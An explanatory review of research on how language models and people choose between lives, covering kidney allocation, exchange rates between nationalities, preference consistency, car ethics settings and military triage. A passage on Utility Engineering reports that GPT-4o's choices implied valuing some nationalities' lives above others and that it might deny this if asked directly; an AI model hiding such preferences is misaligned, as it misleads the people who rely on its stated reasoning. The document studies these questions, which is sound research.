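The models more often changed the ethical theory they cited for a verdict, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. Claude's verdicts may have been stable because it wrote so little, a sentence or two on average.

Agreement between the models hardly changed with thinking, going from 0.78 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without thinking, the average number of pairs that agreed, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Madur warns that this rise is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. It may also be partly due to how Madur selected the scenarios. Because the models had already disagreed on them once, some would probably have shown more agreement on a second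 attempt even if thinking had no effect.

Ten of the scenarios came in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's age, race or nationality. With thinking off, DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten, GPT-5.5 on two, and Claude and Gemini on one each. With thinking on, all four models were inconsistent on one. Thinking may reduce this kind of inconsistency, but a change of one or two scenarios is weak evidence.

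### Choosing who gets a kidney

A hospital is more likely than a carmaker to ask a language model to choose between lives, because doctors already use these models for notes, diagnosis and treatment advice. Dickerson and colleagues compared people's choices with those of nine models from 2024 and 2025. In 14 cases, one kidney was available for two patients, described by age, drinking habits and number of dependants. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They matched people less reliably on dependants. Most people favoured the patient with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

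The researchers also gave the models the eight imaginary patients from the kidney-exchange study. Two DeepSeek models always chose a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old, whatever the patients' health or drinking. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Other traits could affect these models' choices only when the patients were the same age, for DeepSeek, or drank the same amount, for Gemini and Llama. In people's ranking, by contrast, good health and light drinking could together make up for being 70.

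The models also gave much more uniform answers than people did. Only 0.2% to 6.2% of their answers in the 14 cases went against the majority choice, compared with 17% of people's. If a hundred hospitals each used the same model to decide a similar case, almost none of the less favoured patients would get a kidney, whereas about 40 would if a hundred doctors made the decisions and split 60 to 40.

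Uniform answers could result from forced choice, so Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in most cases, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, though still much less than people. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference overall.

The researchers then fine-tuned four small open models, continuing their training on 30 choices from each of 132 people, and had them predict ten more choices by each person. The best model improved from 58% correct to 77%, about the same as a decision tree, a simple program that works through a series of yes-or-no questions. When the data included coin flips, the fine-tuned models learned to use them too, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient.

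Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found almost the opposite behaviour when the choice depended on blame. Their cases involved giving a kidney to one of two patients, only one of whom had damaged their own health by drinking heavily, smoking or using drugs. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people chose the patient without such a history, and most of the rest chose at random. Hosseini and colleagues put the question to 12 models, seven of them both with and without thinking. Most models chose at random nearly every time. Models with thinking picked the patient without the history in 9.4% of answers, compared with 24.7% for models without thinking.

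The models and people held the other patient about equally responsible for the behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But the models rated it much more unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis (5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9 for people). Thinking led most of the models to assign more responsibility, but not to act on it. Hosseini and colleagues warn that a doctor who sees a model blame a patient, as the doctor would, may wrongly expect the model's recommendation to reflect that blame.

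The models' answers depended on whether the patient had known about the risk, while people's hardly did. Models without thinking chose the patient with no such history in 37% of cases when the other patient had known, but in 13% when the other patient had no way of finding out.

Models almost never flipped a coin in the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, but usually chose at random in the one by Hosseini and colleagues. Wording doesn't explain the difference, because Hosseini and colleagues got the same result when they called the random option flipping a coin. They explain their result by noting that their two patients differed only in a behaviour that didn't affect the medical benefit, so blame was the only possible reason to prefer one of them. In the cases of Dickerson and colleagues, a younger patient or a lighter drinker might also get more years from the kidney. Hosseini and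 colleagues also tested newer models, which could account for part of the difference. They did not vary age, so their results give no reason to expect a model to choose at random between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old.

### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known claim that language models value some people more than others comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They showed models two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one of two countries, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders, then gave every outcome a score μ and a spread σ that best predicted the choices:

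probability of choosing X over Y = Φ((μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ(X)² + σ(Y)²))

Φ converts a difference in scores into a probability, as in Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system. For each country, the researchers then fitted a curve to the scores for saving different numbers of people:

score of saving N people = a × ln N + b

Here b is the score for saving one person, and a measures how quickly the score rises with the number saved. The exchange rate between two countries is the number of people from one whose score equals that of a single person from the other. For American and Japanese lives, it is:

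N = e^((b for Japan − b for the United States) / a for the United States)

GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. The model also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues note that it might deny any such preference if asked directly.

"Ten for one" sounds like an extreme bias, but the formula can produce it from a mild one. Suppose that a model chooses one Japanese life over one American life 68% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.46 between the scores if the square root in the first formula equals 1. The exchange rate then depends on a:

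| Value of a | Chance of choosing ten American lives over one | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 10 |

The bias between the countries is the same in every row. The exchange rate reaches ten in the last row because the model hardly responds to the number of lives. A high rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the model has a strong preference for some nationalities, a weak response to the number of lives, or both.

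The question is also ambiguous because it doesn't state that the people in the other option will die. The model has to choose which state of the world it prefers, so it could treat the question as a choice between two pieces of good news rather than a decision about whom to save.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, made the same objection to this study that Bigman and Gray had made to the Moral Machine. When they allowed GPT-4o to answer that it was indifferent, its answers consistently treated human lives as equal in value, whatever the nationality. In separate tests of five models, they changed only the format of survey questions, for example by reversing the order of the answer options. This often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

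The result with the indifferent option shows that a programmer who gives a model only two options may create a ranking by nationality that would not appear if indifference were a third. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o is impartial. Developers train models to avoid answers that look discriminatory, so a model may choose a neutral answer whenever one is available, much as people may describe themselves as fairer than they are.

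The rankings are easy to reproduce. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and outcomes that included saving the lives of people of different religions and nationalities. The fitted scores predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. To see whether the preferences affected anything else, the researchers had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. If the preferences acted as incentives, the models should have written better when winning would fund an outcome they ranked highly.

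Language models did not write better text when the prize was a highly ranked outcome. Judges who couldn't see the prize preferred the text written for such an outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, because a direct instruction to try hard produced the preferred text 76.8% of the time.

This is good evidence against the fear that a model secretly works to save some nationalities at the expense of others. It is less reassuring about triage, where the model's task is to choose between patients, so a biased answer does harm without any hidden motive. Tests for such uses need to resemble them more closely. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes a way to measure how far a cue in the prompt shifts a model's exchange rates, and applies it to emergency triage with one to ten patients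 on each side.

### Whether the choices form a consistent order

An exchange rate only makes sense if the model's choices are consistent. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can describe its choices. Mazeika and colleagues found few such cycles in large models. The scores they fitted predicted 92% of GPT-4o's choices, compared with 50% for a program that answered at random. The fit was better for more capable models.

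Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. They took 100 of the same outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A consistent model should never choose an outcome less often when it becomes more desirable.

| Model | Series with no fall, without thinking | Series with no fall, with thinking |
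|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

Thinking made all three models more consistent, but the largest was less consistent than the middle one in both columns, so consistency did not simply grow with scale. The percentages exaggerate how confused the models are, because a single small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Comparing the rows is more informative, because every model faced the same test.

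In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models' consistency on moral questions by asking which of two wrongs was worse, such as a betrayal or a physical injury. The wrongs violated seven moral principles. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more frequent choices fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. That number fell to eight, including six from GPT-5.2, when the researchers required every choice to have at least 90% probability.

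Still, 36 sets that fit a single order are far more than chance would produce. Seven principles make 21 pairs, which a model could decide in 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways. Only 5,040 of these fit a single order, so random choices would do so about once in 400 sets. The models' choices have some structure, but it is unstable. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, swapping the two options changed the order of the principles or the way the choices departed from a single order. In one case, the swap moved physical harm from the worst wrong in Grok's order to second from the bottom.

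When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent order, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged order did not match the order in any individual set.

This is a problem for the studies of lives too, because an AMCE is an average over thousands of scenarios and an exchange rate combines answers in both orders. A model could have nine AMCEs close to the human averages and still give a different answer in an emergency because the software listed the pensioner before the child. But the researchers asked about wrongs, not whom to save, and they turned thinking off. Thinking removed many inconsistencies in the models that Ajavi and colleagues tested.

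Even a stable ranking of single facts may not predict how a model judges a whole person. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, had ten frontier models compare people by one past act and then by two. The sum of the single-act ratings explained 73% of the differences in the ratings of people with two acts. But all ten models ranked people with one extreme virtue and a minor wrong above people with two minor virtues, although the sums were nearly equal. A hospital that tested a model on age, drinking and health separately could miss similar effects when the model considers all three together.

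### Developers' rules and public input

Developers also give their models general rules about equality. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) lists principles for choosing between a model's possible responses. One is to choose the response that most supports "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Another is to choose the response that is least racist and sexist and that discriminates least by language, religion, opinion, national or social origin, property, birth or "other status". Anthropic included both in the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2023, which it has since rewritten.

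A ranking by nationality or wealth would plainly conflict with the second principle. Age is less clear, because the principle doesn't name it and a programmer would have to decide whether "other status" covers it. The principles also apply to how a response reads, so a model can satisfy them by declining to choose or by choosing at random, even when a hospital needs a decision based on medical benefit. Hosseini and colleagues think training against answers that look discriminatory plausibly strengthens the models' preference for random allocation. They doubt this is the whole explanation, since the models' responses also included arguments that allocation by blame would be unfair.

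In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. This gave the public a say in the model's general principles, but not in how it should choose between a child and an 80-year-old.

Mazeika and colleagues propose changing a model's preferences directly, so that they match those of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people who discuss a question before deciding. In their experiment, they simulated the assembly by drawing profiles of citizens from US census data and having a language model answer for each one. They then trained another model to reproduce the combined preferences, which reduced that model's political bias, including on questions it had not been trained on.

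A simulated assembly is much cheaper than a real one, but it relies on language models to imitate people accurately. When GPT-4o played a progressive, it reversed a preference that real progressives share with conservatives. If simulated citizens exaggerate political differences in the same way, an assembly deciding about status would split along party lines where real voters might agree, and its result would depend on how many members of each party the researchers had selected.

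## Whether preferences should decide, and whose

A citizens' assembly, real or simulated, can show a programmer what its members want. But a rule that steers a machine towards one person and away from another also needs a reason that could be given to the person it endangers. Philosophers and doctors have looked for such reasons mainly in medicine, where hospitals have long had to ration treatment.

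### Reasons for counting age

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, compare one 20-year-old who might live another 60 years with three 70-year-olds who could each live only ten more, and say it is unclear whom to save. A rescue robot would face this choice in a burning house if the 20-year-old were in one room, the three 70-year-olds were in another, and it had time to reach only one.

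A rule that counts lives saves the three 70-year-olds. A rule that counts *life-years*, the years people would live if saved, favours the 20-year-old by 60 years to 30, though it would favour the 70-year-olds if there were seven of them. Persad and colleagues think that both lives and years matter but that neither is enough. Counting years gives an extra year the same weight whether it goes to someone who has already had 70 or someone who has had 20.

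Some health services also adjust life-years for quality. On a scale used by Britain's National Health Service, ten years with moderately impaired mobility count as 8.5 healthy years. If the robot used that scale to choose between two 20-year-olds, it would leave behind the one with impaired mobility, who may value another year just as much.

The *fair innings* argument holds that everyone should get the chance to reach a reasonable age, and that people who have reached it have a weaker claim to be saved than people who haven't. The philosopher John Harris proposed this argument, and *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* puts his original figure at around 70 years, or perhaps 80 today. If a fair innings is 70 years, the three 70-year-olds in the burning house have had theirs, and the robot should save the 20-year-old. If it is 80, all four fall short,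 and the argument needs another rule to compare one shortfall of 60 years with three of ten. Any cut-off also treats people of nearly the same age very differently, such as a 69-year-old and a 71-year-old when the cut-off is 70.

Harris also made the best-known case against ranking people by age. He argued that people want the greatest chance of the longest and best life for themselves, and that justice requires treating these claims equally. A 70-year-old who dies loses all the future she had, just as a 20-year-old does. But treating claims equally doesn't determine which room the robot should enter. It could add up the claims and save the three, or toss a coin to give everyone the same chance. Persad and colleagues object that a coin toss ignores too much, since it would give someone who can gain four months the same chance as someone who can gain 40 years.

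Persad and colleagues propose the *complete lives system*, which combines priority for the young, prognosis, the number of lives saved and a lottery between roughly equal candidates. In a public health emergency, it can also give priority to people whose work saves others. People between about 15 and 40 get the best chance, and infants and old people get lower chances. Persad and colleagues put adolescents ahead of infants because adolescents have received years of care and education, and have formed plans that need a full life to carry out. Moral Machine users ranked the baby first, so a hospital using the complete lives system would go against their preferences on infants but agree with them on old people.

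The system doesn't settle the burning house case either, because youth and prognosis favour saving the 20-year-old, the number of lives favours saving the other three, and Persad and colleagues don't say how to weigh these principles. They call their proposal a framework, not an algorithm, so a programmer would have to supply the weights. In *Standing By Our Principles* (2010), they defended it against Kerstein and Bognar, who wanted to treat the sickest patients first and to consider quality of life. Persad and colleagues reject priority for the sickest because a patient who is healthier today may be worse off later, when the organ or drug is no longer available.

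They answer the charge of ageism by pointing out that everybody who is 65 was once 25. A rule that favours 25-year-olds therefore doesn't disadvantage one group for life, as a rule about race or sex would. They would call it ageist to treat 65-year-olds differently because of stereotypes, but not because they have already had more years. This answer works best when the same rule has applied throughout a person's life. People who are already 70 when a carmaker introduces such a rule are disadvantaged by it and never benefited from it when they were young.

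Reasons from medicine may also not apply to cars. Persad and colleagues designed their system for treatments such as donor hearts, where refusing one patient makes the heart available to another. A car that steers towards an older pedestrian injures someone instead of withholding help, so a person who accepts Foot's distinction could favour the young in medicine but not on the road. Even if the car must injure somebody, people can still disagree about whether death at 80 is a smaller injury than death at eight.

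### Reasons for counting social role

Suppose a building has collapsed and a robot can free either a paramedic or an accountant before the rest falls in. Two other people have reached safety but will bleed to death unless the paramedic treats them. Freeing the paramedic saves three lives and freeing the accountant saves one, so a rule that only counts lives favors the paramedic. Persad and colleagues call this *instrumental value*. Giving priority for this reason doesn't require believing that a paramedic's life is worth more. Even Harris, who wanted equal respect for everyone's wish to live, accepted that people whose help others need to survive have a good claim to priority.

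If the paramedic has two broken arms and can't treat anyone, there is no longer a reason to free them first. Anyone who would still do so is rewarding the occupation, which is a judgement of social worth. Moral Machine respondents' preference for executives over homeless people is the same kind of judgement, because nothing in the drawings suggests that anyone will die without the executive. So is the Seattle dialysis committee's respect for church work.

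Persad and colleagues accept priority only for people who are indispensable, and only in the emergency where they are needed. They point out that funeral directors may be essential to public health in an influenza pandemic, but not when a hospital runs short of intensive-care beds. A doctor on a pedestrian crossing usually doesn't meet this standard, because in a city with thousands of doctors, a colleague can treat most of her patients.

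They also warn that such priorities are open to abuse. During the 1940s, an expert committee gave the new drug penicillin to American soldiers before civilians, and considered how quickly a soldier could return to duty. The public had no say. The committee was also judging people by their instrumental value, but to win a war rather than to save as many patients as possible.

Someone might instead deserve priority for past sacrifices. Persad and colleagues think former organ donors may have such a claim, because they made a serious sacrifice and there are too few donors. A hospital has records of who donated a kidney, but that information about a pedestrian would not be available to a car.

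### Programmers and firms

The best argument for giving programmers some authority is that they cannot delegate every moral choice. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. If its developers had trained it on a crowded New York street, they might have produced a "demon wheelchair" that jostles people. The wheelchair behaved well because its developers had chosen well-behaved people for it to copy. A team that trains a car on public opinion must likewise decide which opinions to leave out, and Kim and colleagues want such teams to state and justify their principles.

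The objection is that carmakers answer to their customers, not to the pedestrians their cars might hit. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, expect market pressure to push carmakers towards protecting passengers, because passengers choose which car to buy or rent.

The law may also treat programmers more strictly than drivers. A driver who stays on course and kills several pedestrians to save himself may be able to plead *necessity*, a defence for people who harm others to escape a danger they didn't cause. The programmer is not in danger, and legal systems differ on whether someone in that position may sacrifice one person to save another. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would excuse someone for programming a car to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger.

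### Owners and the ethical knob

Contissa and colleagues therefore propose letting the passenger choose. Their *ethical knob* is a control with three basic settings: altruistic, which always puts other people first; impartial, which counts everyone equally; and egoistic, which always puts the passenger first. Because accidents involve probabilities, they also describe a continuous version. The passenger picks a weight between 0 and 1 for their own life, and other people's lives get the remainder. The car then compares:

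cost of swerving = passenger's weight × passenger's risk of death

cost of going straight = (1 − passenger's weight) × pedestrian's risk of death

| Passenger's weight | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Pedestrian's risk if it goes straight | Costs (swerve, straight) | The car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25, 0.35 | swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30, 0.28 | goes straight |
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30, 0.36 | swerves |
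| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095, 0.05 | goes straight |

In the last row, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt this would be legal. They want each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow, and would hold both the manufacturer and the passenger liable for a knob that permits more. So lawmakers and manufacturers would still decide how far the owner could turn the knob.

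The best argument for the knob concerns responsibility. The engineer Jason Millar regards such machines as moral proxies that carry out somebody's choice, and thinks the choice should be the user's. Contissa and colleagues add that a passenger whose life is at stake may be able to plead necessity where a programmer could not. The passenger might still have to pay compensation, and an egoistic setting should raise the insurance premium. Contissa and colleagues also think people would accept self-driving cars more readily if they could choose the setting.

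Gogoll and Müller, whose case Contissa and colleagues summarise, want one mandatory setting that minimises harm. Suppose that every accident sets one passenger against two pedestrians, and that you are equally likely to be any of the three. Your chance of dying in such an accident depends on your own setting and everyone else's:

| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
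|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises deaths | 1 in 3 | certain |
| Your car protects you | zero | 2 in 3 |

You are safer with the selfish setting whatever other people choose. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk is 2 in 3 instead of 1 in 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a mandatory setting solves it by taking away the choice.

The solution assumes that people are often pedestrians. Someone who was the passenger in more than half of these accidents would be safer if all cars put their passengers first, while a child who mostly walks would be much safer if none did. A mandatory setting may therefore be best for most people but not for everyone. Another problem, which Bonnefon and colleagues found, is that people say they would be less willing to buy a car that the law requires to sacrifice them.

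*The Ethical Knob* weighs the passenger's life against other people's. When only other people are in danger, Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths whatever the setting, but that doesn't decide between the girl and the older woman, because one person dies either way. A second knob for age could decide it, but a pensioner's safety would then depend on how each car's owner had set the knob.

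*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings and argues for having none. This appeals to people who don't trust any of the groups that might decide, but the car still needs a rule for where to go, and someone has to choose that rule, even if it is Bendel's rule of only braking.

In an early poll in June 2014, the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, asked readers of the website Robohub about Millar's "tunnel problem". A child has fallen in front of a narrow tunnel, and your self-driving car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill you. According to Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), 64% wanted the car to go straight and kill the child. When asked who should decide how the car responds, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% manufacturers or designers.

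The 113 respondents were readers of a robotics website; 93 were men, and 43% were aged 25 to 34. In a sample this size, chance could easily produce the 11-point lead of passengers over lawmakers. Respondents had also just imagined being the passenger, which probably made that answer more attractive. None of those aged 45 or over chose lawmakers. If there were only five of them, this would happen about one time in eight even if people their age were as likely as everyone else to choose lawmakers. The low support for manufacturers is the clearest result.

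### Experts and triage on the battlefield

Doctors, unlike most voters, can judge who will survive and for how long, which is a good argument for leaving triage to them. But a prognosis doesn't settle whether ten more years for one patient matter more than two more years for each of four others. Persad and colleagues say there are no value-free medical criteria, and that talk of "medical need" can hide a moral judgement.

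Relying on professional ethicists doesn't remove the difficulty. Kim and colleagues examine a system that learns from such experts' intuitions. They object that ethicists disagree with one another and that, in experiments, ethicists' intuitions don't differ much from other people's. Showing that ethicists are usually right would require another way of knowing the right answer.

The US military research agency DARPA announced its In the Moment programme in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). The programme deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer, beginning with battlefield triage. Its model was medical imaging, where radiologists may draw the edge of a tumour or an organ in different places, and researchers accept a program's line if it falls within the range that experts draw. DARPA wanted to measure the traits behind experts' decisions,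 build programs that share them, and see which decision-maker medical staff would trust. The programme manager, Matt Turek, rejected fixed risk values for everyone because commanders' aims change from one situation to the next.

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, built such programs from language models. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios, each testing one of six traits:

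- **Protocol focus:** following the rules even when this wastes time or causes unhappiness.
- **Fairness:** valuing nobody more because of group, identity or past actions.
- **Risk aversion:** preferring predictable outcomes.
- **Continuing care:** staying with current patients instead of switching to new ones.
- **Moral desert:** favouring patients who behaved well or did not cause their own injuries.
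- **Utilitarianism:** saving the most people, even if that means withholding care from patients who are unlikely to benefit.

To set a trait, the researchers described its high or low form in the prompt. They sampled five answers for each form and took a vote, counting answers from the opposite form against an option. One version of Llama 2, now an old model, gave the intended answers 83% of the time when the trait was set high and 86% when it was set low, compared with 49% and 51% without instructions.

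The researchers could therefore turn fairness down as easily as up. In their definition, low fairness can mean favouring friends, one's own group or people of high status. *ALIGN* (2025), which describes related software, gives an example in which one of the patients is a wounded thief. The standard model treats the thief first because the injuries are severe. A high setting for moral desert would count in favour of making the thief wait.

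In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report a later test in which 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics, judged the programs. The researchers measured each person's traits, including *merit focus* (how much patients' moral responsibility for the situation affects their priority) and *affiliation focus* (how much belonging to the medic's own unit affects it). Participants then saw decisions by programs that matched their traits to different degrees. When they had to choose between a matched program and the standard one, they delegated to the matched one 85% of the time. That equals the programme's target for its second phase, which *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by the contractor Kitware, gives as a rise from 60% to 85%.

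The 85% comes from a forced choice between two programs, so it can't show how many medics would rather decide for themselves. Similarity was also only weakly correlated with participants' trust in a program (about 0.23), explaining roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

The larger problem is that trusting a program doesn't make its decisions right. A medic who puts his own unit first may trust a program that does the same, but a wounded stranger has reason to object. In the Moment measures whether the person who delegates is satisfied, and the patients have no part in the test. DARPA's comparison with medical imaging is also limited, because radiologists disagree about where a real organ ends, while two medics who disagree about a thief may disagree about what is fair. The right answer may lie outside the range of their views.

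The UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, has tried the method too. Its *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026) describes trials at two bases in October 2025 that covered merit, affiliation, and the quality and quantity of life a patient could expect. Participants reviewed another "medic's" decisions and learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Including quantity of life brings age into the program indirectly, because younger patients usually have more years left.

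### The public and its legislators

Public opinion matters partly because people may not buy cars that follow a rule they reject. It also matters for legitimacy, since everyone on the road shares the risk, including people who never agreed to it, and so has a claim to be heard. Persad and colleagues say that people must be able to understand, discuss and revise a system for rationing treatment, but they add that a fair procedure can still produce an unjust rule.

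The main objection to letting preferences decide, as Kim and colleagues present it, is that facts about what people do or prefer don't by themselves establish what is ethical. Even if most people would spare the executive, it doesn't follow that a car should, just as dishonesty isn't ethical because few people are honest. Philosophers call this kind of inference a step from "is" to "ought". A designer could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed values, but Kim and colleagues reject that premise because whole societies have accepted slavery and racism.

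Calling the preferences "utilities" that the car maximises does not help either. Utilitarians want to maximise something good, such as happiness, but a preference may come from prejudice, and satisfying it might not make anybody happier.

The logical objection is weaker than it may look. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who accepts that facts alone can't yield a moral conclusion but thinks they can contribute to one together with a moral premise. For example:

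1. Hitting at random and sparing the child are both morally permissible.
2. When several rules are permissible, a government should choose the one that most people accept.
3. Most people accept sparing the child.
4. So the government should choose that rule.

This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which step is wrong. A survey supports only the third step. Someone who believes that people have equal claims to life will deny the first, and someone worried about minorities will deny the second, because a majority that wins every vote about age can put all the extra risk on older people. So public opinion can help choose only between rules that are already permissible for other reasons.

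Elected legislators have the best claim to make such a choice binding. They can impose one setting on every car, which is needed to solve the prisoner's dilemma, and voters can remove them. They can also hear from pensioners' groups and engineers, and give reasons for protecting a minority. But legislators depend on the same majorities, and children can't vote for them. A law may also be too general to specify a cost function. A parliament can forbid ranking by age, as some official guidelines do, but it is unlikely to debate how much extra risk to a passenger is acceptable to protect a cyclist, so programmers will choose that number unless a regulator does.

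A referendum would bypass the legislators but not solve this. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare referendums with a more deliberative method, using the question whether patients' responsibility for their own illness should affect their treatment. They conclude that referendums seem legitimate because everyone votes directly, but often produce coarse results that don't capture people's reasons.

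### Filtering preferences through ethical theory

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose the deliberative method in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. After reviewing the Moral Machine's results, they argue that policymakers can't turn such preferences directly into policy but shouldn't disregard them either.

The method builds on *reflective equilibrium*, the political philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together. As *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* explains, researchers find out what the public thinks about a range of cases, then apply several ethical theories to the same cases. Where the theories conflict with the public's judgements, the researchers revise one or the other until the two are consistent.

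The Moral Machine's preferences would probably fare differently under such a test:

- **More lives over fewer.** Utilitarians support this, and so did Foot for cases where someone will be injured whatever the driver does. It would survive.
- **Executives over homeless people.** Counting lives or life-years gives no reason for this unless the executive would live longer, and equal respect rules it out. Users themselves most often chose equality on the slider. It would not survive.
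- **Women over men.** This would fail for the same reason, and almost everyone in Bigman and Gray's survey rejected it when equality was an option.
- **Young over old.** Life-years and fair innings support this, while Harris's equal claims oppose it. The theories don't settle it, so the public's view could.

The public's answers also depend most on the wording of the question when the question is about age, so applying the filter means using the survey to decide the issue on which surveys are least reliable.

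Advocates of the method acknowledge that it isn't clear how to decide whether to revise the theory or the intuition. Whoever runs the exercise also chooses the theories, and a panel that left out equal claims would approve a preference for the young almost automatically. Still, the panel would have to publish reasons that critics could challenge, whereas an average of 40 million clicks doesn't include any reasons.

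Another way to filter preferences is to ask whether their supporters can justify them publicly. On this view, which also owes much to Rawls, a rule that binds everyone needs reasons that people of different religions and outlooks can recognise as reasons, even if they weigh them differently. A homeless person has no such reason to accept that executives matter more. If an 80-year-old woman is told that a girl should be saved first because the girl has had only eight years of life, she can recognise that as a reason. She may accept it or answer that her own life matters just as much to her. Both positions can be justified publicly, so this test also rules out preferences based on status but leaves those based on age in dispute.

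### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, the idea behind the exercise in the ventilator experiment, offers a procedure for such disputes. It prevents people from favouring themselves, but it doesn't tell them what to aim for. In the burning house, you would have an equal chance of being any of the four people:

| What you want | If the robot saves the 20-year-old | If it saves the three 70-year-olds | Your choice |
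|---|---|---|---|
| The best chance of surviving | 25% | 75% | the three |
| The most extra years on average | 15 | 7.5 | the 20-year-old |
| To avoid the worst possible life | the worst is death at 70 | the worst is death at 20 | the 20-year-old |

So someone who chooses impartially can still choose either room. The participants in the ventilator experiment had an easier task, because one patient would die either way and only the number of years differed.

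Contissa and colleagues describe a similar disagreement about cars. A car can go straight, with a 90% risk of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% risk of killing each of three passers-by. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed an algorithm, based on Rawls, that minimises the worst-off person's risk. It makes the car swerve, because 60% is lower than 90%. But swerving means 1.8 expected deaths instead of 0.9. Someone behind the veil of ignorance, who didn't know which of the four people they would be, would have a 45% chance of dying if the car swerved and 22.5% if it went straight. Contissa and colleagues conclude that a rational person in that position would reject Leben's rule. They argue that a person who dies after a 60% risk is no better off than one who dies after a 90% risk, so the size of the risk is the wrong thing to equalise.

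In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) tested the procedure as a way to choose rules for AI. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that helped members of a group, some without knowing their own position in the group. Those who did not know their position were more likely to have the assistant help the worst-off, and their politics did not adequately explain the choice. This gives some hope that left and right could agree on a procedure. But the assistant distributed help in a game, and nobody had to die for someone else to benefit.

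### Different standards for robots

A rule that people accept for humans might not be right for machines if the public expects machines to act differently. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz used the runaway mine train dilemma that Chen and Xie later adopted, in which diverting the train saves four people but kills one. Participants blamed a human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. This difference appeared when a drawing showed a mechanical-looking robot but not when it showed a human-looking one. Earlier studies by the same laboratory found no sign that the difference depended on participants' education, religion or politics.

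The wording may explain why Chen and Xie found almost no difference between the repairman and the robot. Malle and Scheutz report that the difference can vanish when the text emphasises the victim, as in "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of "switch the train onto the side rail". Chen and Xie's text also emphasises the victim. The two studies asked different questions as well. Chen and Xie asked whether the act was permissible, while Malle and Scheutz also asked about blame.

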